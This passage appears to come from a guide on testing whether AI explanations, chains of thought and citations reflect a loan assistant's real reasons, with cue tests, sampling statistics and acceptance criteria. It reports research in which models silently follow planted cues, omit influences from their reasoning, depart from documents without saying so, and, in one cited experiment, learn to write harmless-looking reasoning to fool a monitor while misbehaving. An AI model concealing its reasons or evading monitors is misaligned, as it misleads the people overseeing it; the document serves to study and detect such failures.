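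Suppose the lender adds a language-model assistant for its loan officers. It reads an applicant's file and the lender's written policy, recommends approval or refusal, and gives reasons. These could be an explanation written after the recommendation, a chain of thought, a summary of that chain of thought, or citations to documents. For each, the reviewer needs to know whether it is a rationale, which affected the recommendation, or only a justification, which may not have affected it.

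### Four kinds of account

An officer who has read the recommendation can ask the assistant to explain it. The assistant writes this explanation after making the recommendation, so the explanation cannot have helped to produce it. It may still describe the causes correctly, but the way the model writes it does not ensure this. Barez and colleagues recount a study that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model partly used a kind of lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, and left out the lookup. The reviewer should treat such an explanation as a justification until a test shows that it describes the causes.

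The assistant may instead write a chain of thought before it recommends anything. It then works from that text as well as from the file, so the written steps can be real causes of the recommendation, though they aren't always. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct figure, 13, in the next step without comment. The other sides are 5 and 12, so a longest side of 16 would give a perimeter of 33. The model correctly answers 30, so the 13 must have come from something outside the text.

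A tester can check whether a step in a model's written reasoning affects the answer by deleting the step and letting the model continue. Barez and colleagues describe a model that still gave 12 as the square root of 144 after researchers had deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12", so that step had little effect. A changed answer is harder to interpret, because the edited text may be unlike anything the model would write, and that alone may have disrupted its output.

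Some of a model's computation also leaves no readable trace. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports giving models meaningless filler text in place of written reasoning. This raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45.8 to 57.0 per cent on arithmetic and from 71.8 to 81.8 per cent on four-digit multiplication. The filler evidently let the model do more computation, but nobody could learn what it computed by reading the filler. The effect varied between models, and GPT-5.2 gained little on arithmetic and nothing on multiplication.

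Many commercial models hide the chain of thought and return only a summary, which can leave out a reason that the chain of thought gave. Suppose the assistant's chain of thought names the real reason in 70 of 100 cases, and the summary keeps it in 80 per cent of those. The officer then sees the real reason in 56 cases. Of the other 44, the reason was missing from the chain of thought in 30 and dropped from the summary in 14, but a reviewer who has only the summaries cannot tell which is which. The reviewer would need the raw chains of thought, which METR obtained for its evaluations but an ordinary customer usually cannot get.

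Finally, the assistant may cite a passage from a document it retrieved, such as the lending policy. The citation is a justification if the passage supports the sentence that cites it. It is a rationale only if the model also relied on the passage, which requires a different check.

### The cue test

The standard test of a model's stated reasons is to plant an influence and see whether the model admits to it:

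1. Ask each question normally and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a cue that points to a different answer. For the assistant, this could be a note in the file giving a senior officer's opinion.
3. Keep the questions where the answer changed to the one in the cue.
4. Count how many of the stated reasons for those answers mention the cue as an influence.

The disclosure rate is the count from step 4 divided by the number of questions kept in step 3. Suppose the reviewer asks for a recommendation on 200 past applications. The note changes 80 answers, and the stated reasons mention it in 28 of them, so the disclosure rate is 28/80 = 35 per cent. In the other 52 cases, an officer would read an argument about income and debts without learning that a colleague's opinion had changed the recommendation.

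The rate excludes the 120 unchanged answers because there is no evidence that the note affected them, and an account that leaves it out may be accurate. If they were included, the rate would no longer measure how often the assistant admits to an influence. Counting all 120 as failures to disclose would lower the rate to 28/200 = 14 per cent. If the assistant mentioned the note in 60 of them only to reject it, counting those 60 as successes would raise the rate to 88/200 = 44 per cent.

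Some of the 80 answers may have changed by chance, since a language model can answer the same question differently each time. The reviewer can estimate how many by asking all 200 questions a second time without the note. If 10 answers change, then the note did not influence roughly 10 of the 80, and the disclosure rate among the remaining 70 could be as high as 40 per cent. Even if no answers changed by chance, 28 out of 80 is compatible with a true rate from about 25 to 46 per cent.

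### Results from 2023 to 2026

Turpin and colleagues (2023) made the test well known using GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, both now obsolete. In one version, the correct answer to every example question in the prompt had the same letter. According to Barez and colleagues, the models often chose that letter for the new question, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and supported whatever answer the models had picked.

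Reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought, also often fail to disclose what changed their answers. In 2025 Anthropic tested two of them with six kinds of cue in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. When a cue changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the cue 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. Chains of thought that left out the cue tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a reviewer should not take a long, detailed account as a sign that it is complete.

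*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 reasoning models with published weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions and cues that always pointed to a wrong answer. The cues changed 10,276 answers, and the models disclosed the cue in 69.7 per cent of those cases. The rate depended on the cue and on the model, ranging from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not reliably disclose cues more often.

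| What the cue told the model | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| An expert believed this was the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata listed this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Somebody had obtained this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The models mentioned hints that involved rule-breaking more often than hints that involved social pressure. This is a problem for the lender, because its files are more likely to contain a colleague's opinion or an earlier decision than a stolen answer key. Young also cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. A reviewer should therefore include some cues that point to the right answer.

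These percentages are hard to compare between studies. Young measured 74.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice Anthropic's figure, and suggests that more explicit cues, a less strict judge and updates to the model may explain the gap. Changing only the judge can also change the result. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), a companion paper, reports three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses. A keyword search gave a disclosure rate of 74.4 per cent, and the search plus a panel of language models gave 82.6 per cent. A single model instructed to judge whether the reasoning depended on the cue gave the 69.7 per cent above. For Qwen3.5-27B, the panel and the single model differed by 30.6 percentage points. A supplier who quotes a disclosure rate should therefore also provide the cues, the judge's instructions and a sample of responses for the reviewer to read.

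Another result from Young matters more for a finished product. In a rough keyword count, the cue appeared in about 87.5 per cent of chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. If the lender's officers see only the final answer, a good disclosure rate in the chain of thought is little guide to what they will learn, so the reviewer should run the test on the text that appears on the officers' screens.

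### Tasks that a model cannot do silently

A model can follow an expert's opinion without working anything out, and so without writing about the opinion. Harder tasks may be different. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (August 2025) describes tests with maths questions that a model had failed in all ten attempts. Each question came with a clue, so a right answer showed that the model had used the clue. Some clues stated the answer, while others took work to decode. For example, one clue was an email saying that the answer was four more than the solution to a puzzle about a donkey eating pasta.

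METR examined 21,272 runs in which the clue was too complex for the model to use without writing out its reasoning. A model plausibly left out both its working and any mention of the clue in only three of those runs. This is strong evidence that reasoning text is informative when a model needs it to do the task.

The result depends on a relaxed standard, though. In METR's example, the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that a dream told it to multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7. This passes because the arithmetic is visible, even though the model's account of where the numbers came from is false. When METR required the model to mention the clue, it did not do so reliably, even when the clue was complex. The relaxed standard may be enough for someone watching for dangerous plans, but a loan officer needs the stricter one because they want to know where a reason came from.

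METR also had to use an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them more than 85 per cent of the time. METR acknowledges that this prompt may have made the models mention the clues more often. Low use of cues is a problem for any reviewer, because a cue that changes only 4 answers out of 200 leaves too few cases to calculate a useful disclosure rate.

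METR then had another language model, OpenAI's o3, read the reasoning without seeing the clue and judge whether the first model had used one. It detected 99.3 per cent of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8 per cent of those that didn't. If 100 of 10,000 runs used a clue, a detector with these error rates would catch about 99 of them and also flag about 376 runs that didn't. Only about one flag in five would be right, so the detector would be useful for choosing which runs to test further but too unreliable to settle whether a particular run used a clue.

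In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (2026), Dhoot compared simple and complex cues on 11 models, including GPT-5.5. A complex cue might say the answer is the letter (X + D) mod 4, where A is 0, B is 1 and so on. X + D is then 23 + 3 = 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 and points to C. With simple cues, every model silently followed the cue more often than it chose the same answer without one. The difference was 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex cues, it was at most 5 points for any model.

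Dhoot notes that the models may have ignored complex cues because they could not decode them or because they were less inclined to follow them, and the experiment cannot show which. Models also differ in which tasks they need written reasoning for. Most of those tested needed it to multiply large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. A supplier who argues that a task forces the model to write out its reasoning therefore has to demonstrate this for the model in the product, and again after each upgrade. Comparing an applicant's debts with a limit is easy for current models, so the lender's assistant could probably do it without writing out its reasoning.

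Training can also make reasoning text less informative. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which developers rewarded a model for reasoning that looked acceptable to a monitor. The model learned to write harmless-looking text while continuing to misbehave. The reviewer should ask whether the supplier, or the company that trained the model, rewarded the model for how its reasoning looked.

### What a disclosure rate measures

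Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the cue test measures whether a model's account includes one known influence, not whether the account is faithful. Any short account of a large computation must leave things out, so one that omits the cue may still be accurate in what it includes.

They support this with several experiments, mostly on small models. In their own cue tests, at least 80 per cent of the changed answers came with reasoning that did not mention the cue. But when they replaced that reasoning with three dots, the answer often changed again, in up to 60 per cent of cases for one model and type of cue, so the reasoning had affected the answer. They also sampled many responses to each question. When the cue was a professor's opinion, one model had a nearly 90 per cent chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. When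 cues were hidden in metadata or formatting, extra attempts hardly raised the small models' chance of mentioning them.

Their most interesting experiment separates the effect of the cue from the effect of the reasoning that the cue influences. Suppose the assistant gives approval a 10 per cent probability when the file contains no note from the senior officer.

| Note in the file? | Reasoning text given to the assistant | Probability of approval |
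|---|---|---|
| No | Written without the note | 10% |
| Yes | Written without the note | 40% |
| No | Written with the note, but not mentioning it | 35% |

Suppose adding only the note raises the probability by 30 points, which is the note's direct effect. Suppose swapping only the reasoning raises it by 25 points, perhaps because the new text focuses on the applicant's strengths. This is the note's indirect effect. With the professor's opinion as the cue, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The reasoning therefore influenced the models' answers, even though it didn't mention the professor.

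The objection is correct, and a reviewer should report the result as "disclosure of this cue" instead of "faithfulness". But this doesn't help someone who needs the real reason. A text that argues for the senior officer's conclusion without mentioning the senior officer can mislead its reader even if it is a real step in the computation. The loan officer also sees only one account, not sixteen. And a US refusal notice that leaves out a principal reason breaks the rules, whether one calls the account unfaithful or incomplete.

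Barez and colleagues point out that a model that always mentions the planted cue may still describe steps that had no effect, or omit causes that nobody planted. A high disclosure rate is therefore limited evidence, and it is even less informative if the model was trained for the test. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method that gained 35 percentage points in tests with planted hints but only 2 points on more general questions.

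### Test the reasons the model gives

The cue test estimates how candid a model's accounts are in general. The reviewer can check a particular account as they would an attribution, by changing the fact it names, but should run each version many times. Karvonen and colleagues sampled 30 responses to each version of a prompt. In one case, a model had turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because of the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". When they changed "I'm hooked on" to "I love", the story stayed a comedy. A complete investigation, in which an AI agent ran 5 to 15 such experiments, cost about $1 to $2.

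Suppose the lender's assistant recommends refusal in 28 of 30 runs, and its stated reason is that the applicant's debts are 55 per cent of income. The reviewer changes the debts to 30 per cent throughout the file and repeats the runs. If refusals fall to 3 in 30, the debts were a cause. If there are still 27 refusals, the account is probably wrong, unless the file contains another sufficient reason for refusal. As with attributions, the reviewer should also change facts that the account did not mention, such as the broker's name or an earlier decision.

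### Citations

A reviewer can check whether a cited source supports a sentence by reading the passage, without running the model. To find out whether the model used the source, the reviewer has to change the source, run the model again and see whether the answer changes.

For example, the assistant recommends refusing an applicant whose debts are 55 per cent of income. It writes that its reason is the lender's limit of 50 per cent, and cites section 4 of the lender's policy. Section 4 does set that limit, so the citation supports the sentence. The reviewer then changes the limit to 60 per cent in a copy of the policy and asks again. If the assistant now recommends approval, it was using the policy. If it still recommends refusal and cites section 4 for a limit of 50 per cent, the figure came from somewhere else, perhaps another document or the model's training data. The new figure should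 be plausible, and the reviewer has to change the limit everywhere it appears in the documents.

| | Answer follows the edited source | Answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Original source supports the sentence** | The model relied on the source | The citation is only a justification |
| **Original source does not support it** | The model used the source but misread it | The citation is no evidence for the sentence |

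Suppose the reviewer checks 100 cited sentences and finds that the sources support 90 of them. The reviewer then edits those 90 sources, and the answer changes to match the edit in 63 cases. The supplier can truthfully advertise 90 per cent accurate citations, but the test confirmed that the model relied on its source for only 63 of the 100 sentences. The other 27 supported sentences are correct today, but could become false if the lender changes its policy and the assistant keeps repeating the old one.

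A model may also deliberately depart from a source it has seen. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examines what models do with documents whose content they oppose. In 65.1 per cent of its reasoning texts, a Claude Sonnet model argued that the document was misinformation and then produced an output unfaithful to it. GPT-4o's most common failure was to depart from the document without saying so, while DeepSeek-V3 remained faithful in 81.3 per cent of cases. A reader who saw only Claude's reasoning might mistake it for responsible caution, because it does not show that the task was to follow the document. Lending policies are seldom so contentious, but the reviewer should include any documents that a model might consider unfair or wrong.

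The list of citations can also be incomplete. If the file contains a letter from the broker that the assistant never cites, the reviewer should remove the letter and see whether the recommendation changes.

### What to accept as evidence

| Text | What a reviewer may accept it as evidence of | Further checks before calling it a rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation after the answer | The model can state a justification, whose facts and logic the reviewer can check against the file | Change the facts it names, then some that it omits |
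| Chain of thought | Reasons that the model may have used, especially on a task it cannot do without writing | The same changes, a cue test, and deletion of important steps |
| Provider's summary | What the provider reports about the chain of thought | Comparison with raw chains of thought, then the checks for those |
| Citation | The source supports the sentence, once somebody has read it | Edit the cited source and remove uncited ones |

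Where the reviewer has the model's weights, patching its activations can provide additional evidence about whether a written step affected the answer.

An account that includes a bad reason for the answer deserves more attention than one that gives only good reasons. If the assistant writes that it is following the senior officer's opinion, the reviewer should at once remove the opinion and check whether the answer changes. The account alone doesn't prove that the opinion influenced the answer, because models sometimes report faults they don't have.

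The lender can avoid much of this work by changing the design. Young describes a method called Faithful CoT, in which a language model translates a question into a short program and ordinary software runs the program to get the answer. The program accurately shows how the software reached the answer, although the model can still translate the question wrongly. The method works only for tasks that can be written as a program, such as applying a policy with numerical limits. The lender's refusal letters already have a safer design, because the language model only puts the software's reasons into words. Once the reviewer has tested those reasons, they only need to check that each letter states them and adds no others.

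## Write acceptance criteria and keep the review record

No product can fail the requirement "the model must be explainable", because a supplier can always produce something that counts as an explanation. The reviewer should replace it with criteria that a bad product would fail, and get both parties to agree on them before testing starts.

### A sample criterion and its faults

The 2026 ISTQB syllabus by Dussa-Zieger and colleagues gives an example in which an explainability tool for a nuclear power plant's control system must map "100% of the relationships between inputs and outputs" of the model, with an average accuracy of at least 99.9 per cent. Nobody could carry out this test, even though its numbers make it look stricter than most explainability clauses. A dangerous system could also pass a partial version of it.

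A model that reads 20 sensors, each with 100 possible values, has 10⁴⁰ possible inputs. Testers would have to use a sample, but the criterion doesn't specify a sample size or confidence level.

The average is a worse problem because it can hide failures in emergencies. Suppose the testers try 100,000 situations, of which 100 are emergencies. A tool that is right about every ordinary situation and wrong about every emergency has an average accuracy of exactly 99.9 per cent, so it passes.

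Even if an explanation matched every output, that would not show how the model works. Suppose all of the suspect broker's customers, and nobody else, applied through one branch of the lender. An explanation based on the branch would predict every past score of the original loan model, which uses only the broker's name. It would become wrong once one of those customers applied through a different branch.

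The syllabus gives this criterion only as a one-line illustration. Its chapter on model testing defines criteria more carefully, with a measure, a margin of error and a confidence level. For example, measuring accuracy to within 4 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence takes 601 test cases. Criteria for explanations can have the same three parts.

### What to put in a criterion

*In Terms of Explainability* (2026) proposes a template in which a system must be explainable to a named group, in a named context, with respect to a named thing. The template defines what the requirement covers, but the reviewer still has to add a test and specify which result counts as failure.

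Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026), in *From Quality Properties to Practice*, list ten properties of a well-written explainability requirement. For example, it should be verifiable, cover only one thing, and state who does what, when, and with what result. Writers should avoid words such as "appropriate" and "intuitive". One of the worst-rated requirements in the study was for explanations that would make a mathematics app's interface "easier to understand". It did not specify which parts of the interface were confusing, when the explanations should appear, or how to check them.

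A language model had helped write that requirement. In a test with six practitioners, this kind of help cut the average writing time by 23.5 per cent, and 18 developers saw no significant difference in quality. The samples are small, but a reviewer could reasonably use a language model for a first draft. Practitioners ranked correctness highly, but Obaidi and colleagues left it off their list because nobody can judge from the wording alone whether a requirement, however precise, meets the real need.

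It also helps to state how far back the explanation must go. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* distinguishes explanations of how a model used an applicant's details from those that also cover how the training data produced the model. "The broker's name raised the score" is enough for a refusal letter. To prevent similar faults, an engineer also needs to know about the factory that closed.

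### Four criteria for the loan product

The thresholds below are invented. A real lender should set them according to the harm that a failure would do.

| Subject | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Stated reasons | Of 300 refusal letters drawn at random, none fails any of the three checks listed below. |
| Model logic | The supplier delivers the formula and the data-preparation code that the product runs. Using only these, a validator calculates the scores of 300 applications, half of them invented and unusual, and every result is within 0.01 of the product's score. |
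| User benefit | In a randomised trial on the finished screens, officers with explanations overrule at least 10 percentage points more of the planted wrong scores than officers without them, and at most 2 points more of the right ones. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the first difference excludes zero. |
| Stability after retraining | On 300 applications that both versions refuse, the share of leading reasons that differ between versions is at most 10 percentage points above the share that differ between two runs on the old version. Otherwise the new version waits until the validation team has found out why. |

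For the stated reasons, the reviewer first fixes a harmless reference value for every feature, such as "no missed payments". The checks on each letter are:

1. Replace all the facts that the letter names with their reference values. The risk must fall below 0.20.
2. Test each named fact separately. The risk must change by at least 0.01 either when the reviewer replaces only that fact, or when the reviewer restores only that fact after the first check.
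3. Go back to the original application and replace each unnamed fact in turn. No single replacement may lower the risk by 0.10 or more.

A letter that gives debts as the reason when the model used only the broker's name fails the first check, because the risk stays at 0.60. With the broker added, the letter would pass the first check but fail the second, because the debts still don't affect the risk. For the loan network that scores 0.40 when an applicant has both a missed payment and high debt, a letter that named only the debt would fail the third check, because removing the missed payment lowers the risk by 0.30.

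If the validator only compared scores, the criterion for model logic would contain the same mistake as the syllabus. The reviewer should also check that the delivered files have the same fingerprint (a short code calculated from a file's contents) as the files on the live system. The validator should do the calculation by hand or in a simple spreadsheet, because a neural network's formula would also pass this test if a computer did the calculation.

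If the lender has accepted an opaque model, it needs a weaker criterion based on the model's behaviour. The syllabus describes a suitable technique, metamorphic testing, in which the tester changes an input and checks that the output moves in the expected direction. The tester doesn't need to know the correct output. For the loan product, the criterion could be that adding a missed payment never lowers the predicted risk in any of 300 applications. This would expose some faults in the model's logic without explaining that logic.

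The hypothetical trial in which explanations reduced detection of wrong scores from 40 to 30 per cent would fail the criterion for user benefit.

### What stability after retraining can mean

If retraining makes the model rely on different features, a faithful explanation has to change too, so the criterion should not forbid changes in the reasons. It treats a large change as a reason to investigate, and the letters from the new version have to pass the checks on stated reasons again. The syllabus likewise treats an updated model as a new system that has to be tested again.

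Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 models on the same 30,000 Taiwanese credit card accounts, changing only the random seed. The models were about equally accurate, with AUCs between 0.774 and 0.781. The applicant's credit limit was the most important feature in 96 of them and the second most important in the other four. But one feature from the middle of the list had 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st. A standard measure of overall agreement was 0.98 out of 1, which hid such unstable ranks. Lin and Wang ranked features for each model as a whole, and the reasons for individual refusals may be less stable.

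Explanations can also change when the model does not. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, repeated the same SHAP analysis of the same trained models, drawing a new set of 100 background records each time. For one neural network trained on a large loan dataset, the leading feature differed in 42.9 per cent of comparisons between runs. On a small German credit dataset, a network of the same type kept its leading feature in about 96 to 97 per cent of runs. If a lender using the first network compared one run from before retraining with one from after, it could easily blame retraining for changes caused by the sampling. The criterion therefore subtracts the changes between runs on the old version.

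Suppliers can reduce this noise in a way that makes the explanations worse. Hwang and colleagues found that summarising the background records into clusters made repeated runs agree much more closely. On the large loan dataset, however, the top three features then often differed from those obtained with the full background data. Reasons that stay stable across runs therefore still have to pass the checks on stated reasons.

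The choice of measure also matters. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) uses three measures to compare yearly credit models. One is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of importances are in the same proportions. Suppose an applicant's two largest attributions are 0.20 for debt and 0.19 for missed payments, and retraining swaps the two values. The cosine similarity is 0.999, but the letter now gives a different main reason.

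### How many cases to test

If a proportion p of all letters is false, the chance of finding no false letter in a random sample of n is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1 per cent and n at 300, this is 4.9 per cent. A reviewer who finds no failures in 300 cases can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. (The syllabus gives 299, which is the exact minimum.)

| False letters found in 300 | Failure rate is below, with 95% confidence |
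|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2.1% |

Two failures in 300 do not show that the product meets the 1 per cent limit. The observed rate is 0.7 per cent, but a product with a true rate of 1.5 per cent would do at least this well about one time in six.

A test that allows no failures can also reject a good product. If only 1 letter in 1,000 is false, the product still has a 26 per cent chance of failing a test of 300 letters. With 628 letters and up to two failures allowed, the reviewer can make the same claim about the 1 per cent limit, and this product's chance of failing drops to about 3 per cent. The parties should choose one of these plans in advance, because a supplier who switches to the second plan after failing the first gets another chance to pass by luck.

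Random sampling can miss rare groups. Suppose 0.5 per cent of refused applicants have just moved to the country, and every one of them gets a false reason. A random sample of 300 letters has a 22 per cent chance of including none of these applicants. A larger sample would not solve the problem, because the overall failure rate of 0.5 per cent is within the 1 per cent limit even though everyone in the group gets a false reason.

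The solution is to sample each important group separately (stratified sampling). If 59 letters from a group contain no failures, the reviewer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the group's failure rate is below 5 per cent. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent takes 299 letters with no failures, the same number as for the whole population. If the group has received fewer letters than the sample requires, the reviewer can check all of them and add invented applications. This method does not protect groups that nobody has listed.

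### What the record has to contain

A second reviewer should be able to repeat the work without asking the first one anything.

| Item | Example for the loan product | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Fingerprints of the model and the data-preparation code | The second reviewer tests a retrained model that gives the same decisions for different reasons |
| Data | The 300 applications, how the reviewer drew them, and any exclusions | A new sample gives different results and nobody can tell why |
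| Method | Interventional Shapley values, with the name and version of the software | Another version of the method credits features that the model never uses |
| Settings | Number of samples, and whether the method explained the risk or the decision | The size and order of the reasons change |
| Baseline | The reference applicant, or the background records themselves | The broker's share of the score goes from 0.27 to 0 |
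| Seeds | The random seeds and the full output of every run | The second reviewer cannot separate an error from sampling noise |
| Discarded runs | Every run, with its date and the reason for rejecting it | A lucky pass looks like the only attempt |
| Disagreements | Conflicting results from other methods or reviewers | The verdict seems more certain than it is |

Saving the output of each run as well as the seeds avoids depending on the seeds to reproduce it. In part of Hwang and colleagues' work, one of the software's seed settings had no effect, so they could not fully control the sampling.

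The calculation that justifies the sample size also shows why discarded runs matter. A product with a 1 per cent failure rate passes the test of 300 letters about 5 per cent of the time. If the supplier repeats the test on ten fresh samples of that size, the chance of at least one pass is about 40 per cent. A reader who saw only the successful run would not know to discount it.

*Measurable Does Not Imply Transportable* (2026) is a good example of this kind of record. Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi studied explanations of maize yields from field trials over several years. Before testing their method on the 2024 harvest, they fixed the 16 weather and soil measures and the way of comparing explanations, and forecast that the explanation of average yields would match the earlier one with a cosine similarity of 0.831. The result was 0.811, inside the range they had set. They made no forecast for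 the explanation of how the effects varied with the plants' genes, because its past results had varied too much. They also reported that incompatible software had crashed their first run, and labelled the analyses they had added later.

Their results also support retesting every year. When they resampled data from the same period, the detailed explanations had similarities of 0.77 to 0.95. When they compared one period with the next year, in the tests for 2020 to 2023, the similarities were only 0.01 to 0.36. These results are for maize rather than credit, but a lender should not assume that reasons that are stable within this year's data will hold next year.

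### Interpretability requirements and provenance

Vonderhaar and colleagues argue that nobody can yet measure interpretability as existing work defines it. They propose breaking an interpretability requirement down into requirements to save the model's provenance, meaning the history of its data and development. For a simple linear model, the development software must save the training data, the test data, the preparation steps and the final formula, and a tester can check whether each one is there. The researchers treat the interpretability requirement as met if the saved records allow someone to interpret the model.

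This worked well for the linear model, whose formula they reproduced in a spreadsheet. Their other demonstration used a classifier that predicted whether people had high incomes. They could not reproduce its behaviour from the records, so they also saved counterfactual explanations and used them to sketch which inputs led to which prediction. They count this requirement as verified too, but the argument is much weaker here. The saved files prove only that somebody generated counterfactuals, and a neural network with perfect records can still be opaque. Part of the difference comes from definitions, since Vonderhaar and colleagues use "interpretability" for insight into patterns in the data and "explainability" for insight into the model.

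Their list of what to save is still useful. It includes who collected the data and when, the rules for including or excluding cases, who labelled them, who carried out each preparation step and when, and the software environment. For the loan product, such a record would show that an engineer had replaced missing incomes with the average. Most of the data scientists in the experiment with planted faults overlooked this kind of change in their charts. However, Vonderhaar and colleagues report that common tracking tools do not handle preparation steps properly. The tool they chose stored the steps under model parameters, where a second reviewer might not look. The reviewer should therefore ask a colleague to reproduce one result from the record before closing the review.

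### When no technique is reliable enough

Sometimes the explanations fail their tests and the supplier has nothing better. The lender then has several options, which it can combine:

- It can use a simpler model, such as a scorecard, and accept some loss of accuracy.
- It can narrow the use. The opaque model could approve applications but never refuse them, with an officer deciding the rest from the file without seeing the score.
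- It can limit the output. If the opaque model may move a scorecard's risk by at most 0.05 in either direction, it can never cause the refusal of anyone whom the scorecard puts below 0.15.
- It can have an officer review every refusal, provided that a trial has shown that officers catch the model's errors.
- It can test behaviour more heavily, for example by changing the broker's name on every application and comparing refusal rates for every recorded group each month.

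Unlike the others, the output limit caps the damage from faults that nobody has found or understood. The duty to give true reasons still applies, so any refusal the opaque model causes needs an explanation that passes.

Financial supervisors recommend similar measures. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise a 2025 paper by the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, which suggests that insurers consider simpler models where the risks are high or the explanation tools have limitations. Insurers could also use complex models only to challenge and fine-tune traditional ones. If a model may be unreliable in new conditions, it should fail safely or hand the case to a person.

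Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, writing in their own names rather than for a regulator, would go further in allowing opaque models. Supervisors could waive part of an explainability standard if a complex model clearly and significantly outperforms simpler ones and falls only slightly short of the standard. In return, the firm would monitor the model's outputs, test often whether they are repeatable, and strengthen human oversight. It would also install circuit breakers, which stop the model automatically in extreme situations, and be ready to withdraw the model quickly. For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, supervisors could allow only certain uses or set a floor on the result.

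One objection is that such safeguards replace understanding instead of providing it. Some supervisors are stricter. In a 2001 document cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, wrote that a black box that bank staff do not understand well gives no confidence in the bank's credit ratings. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates considers a model from an outside supplier unfit for purpose if the firm does not fully understand it.

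The objection is strong against some of the safeguards. The original loan model would pass every repeatability test because it gives the same wrong answer each time. A circuit breaker acts only on conditions that somebody foresaw, and human oversight is weak if officers accept most wrong scores. A waiver for models that fall "slightly" short requires someone to measure the shortfall, which is difficult if the explanation techniques are the problem.

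But the hard line would exclude even a model that makes fewer mistakes than the scorecard, including fewer refusals of people who would have repaid. A reasonable compromise is to let safeguards justify limited use of the product but not satisfy the explainability criterion. The reviewer should record that criterion as failed, name the person who accepted the risk, and state the limits on use and a date for retesting.
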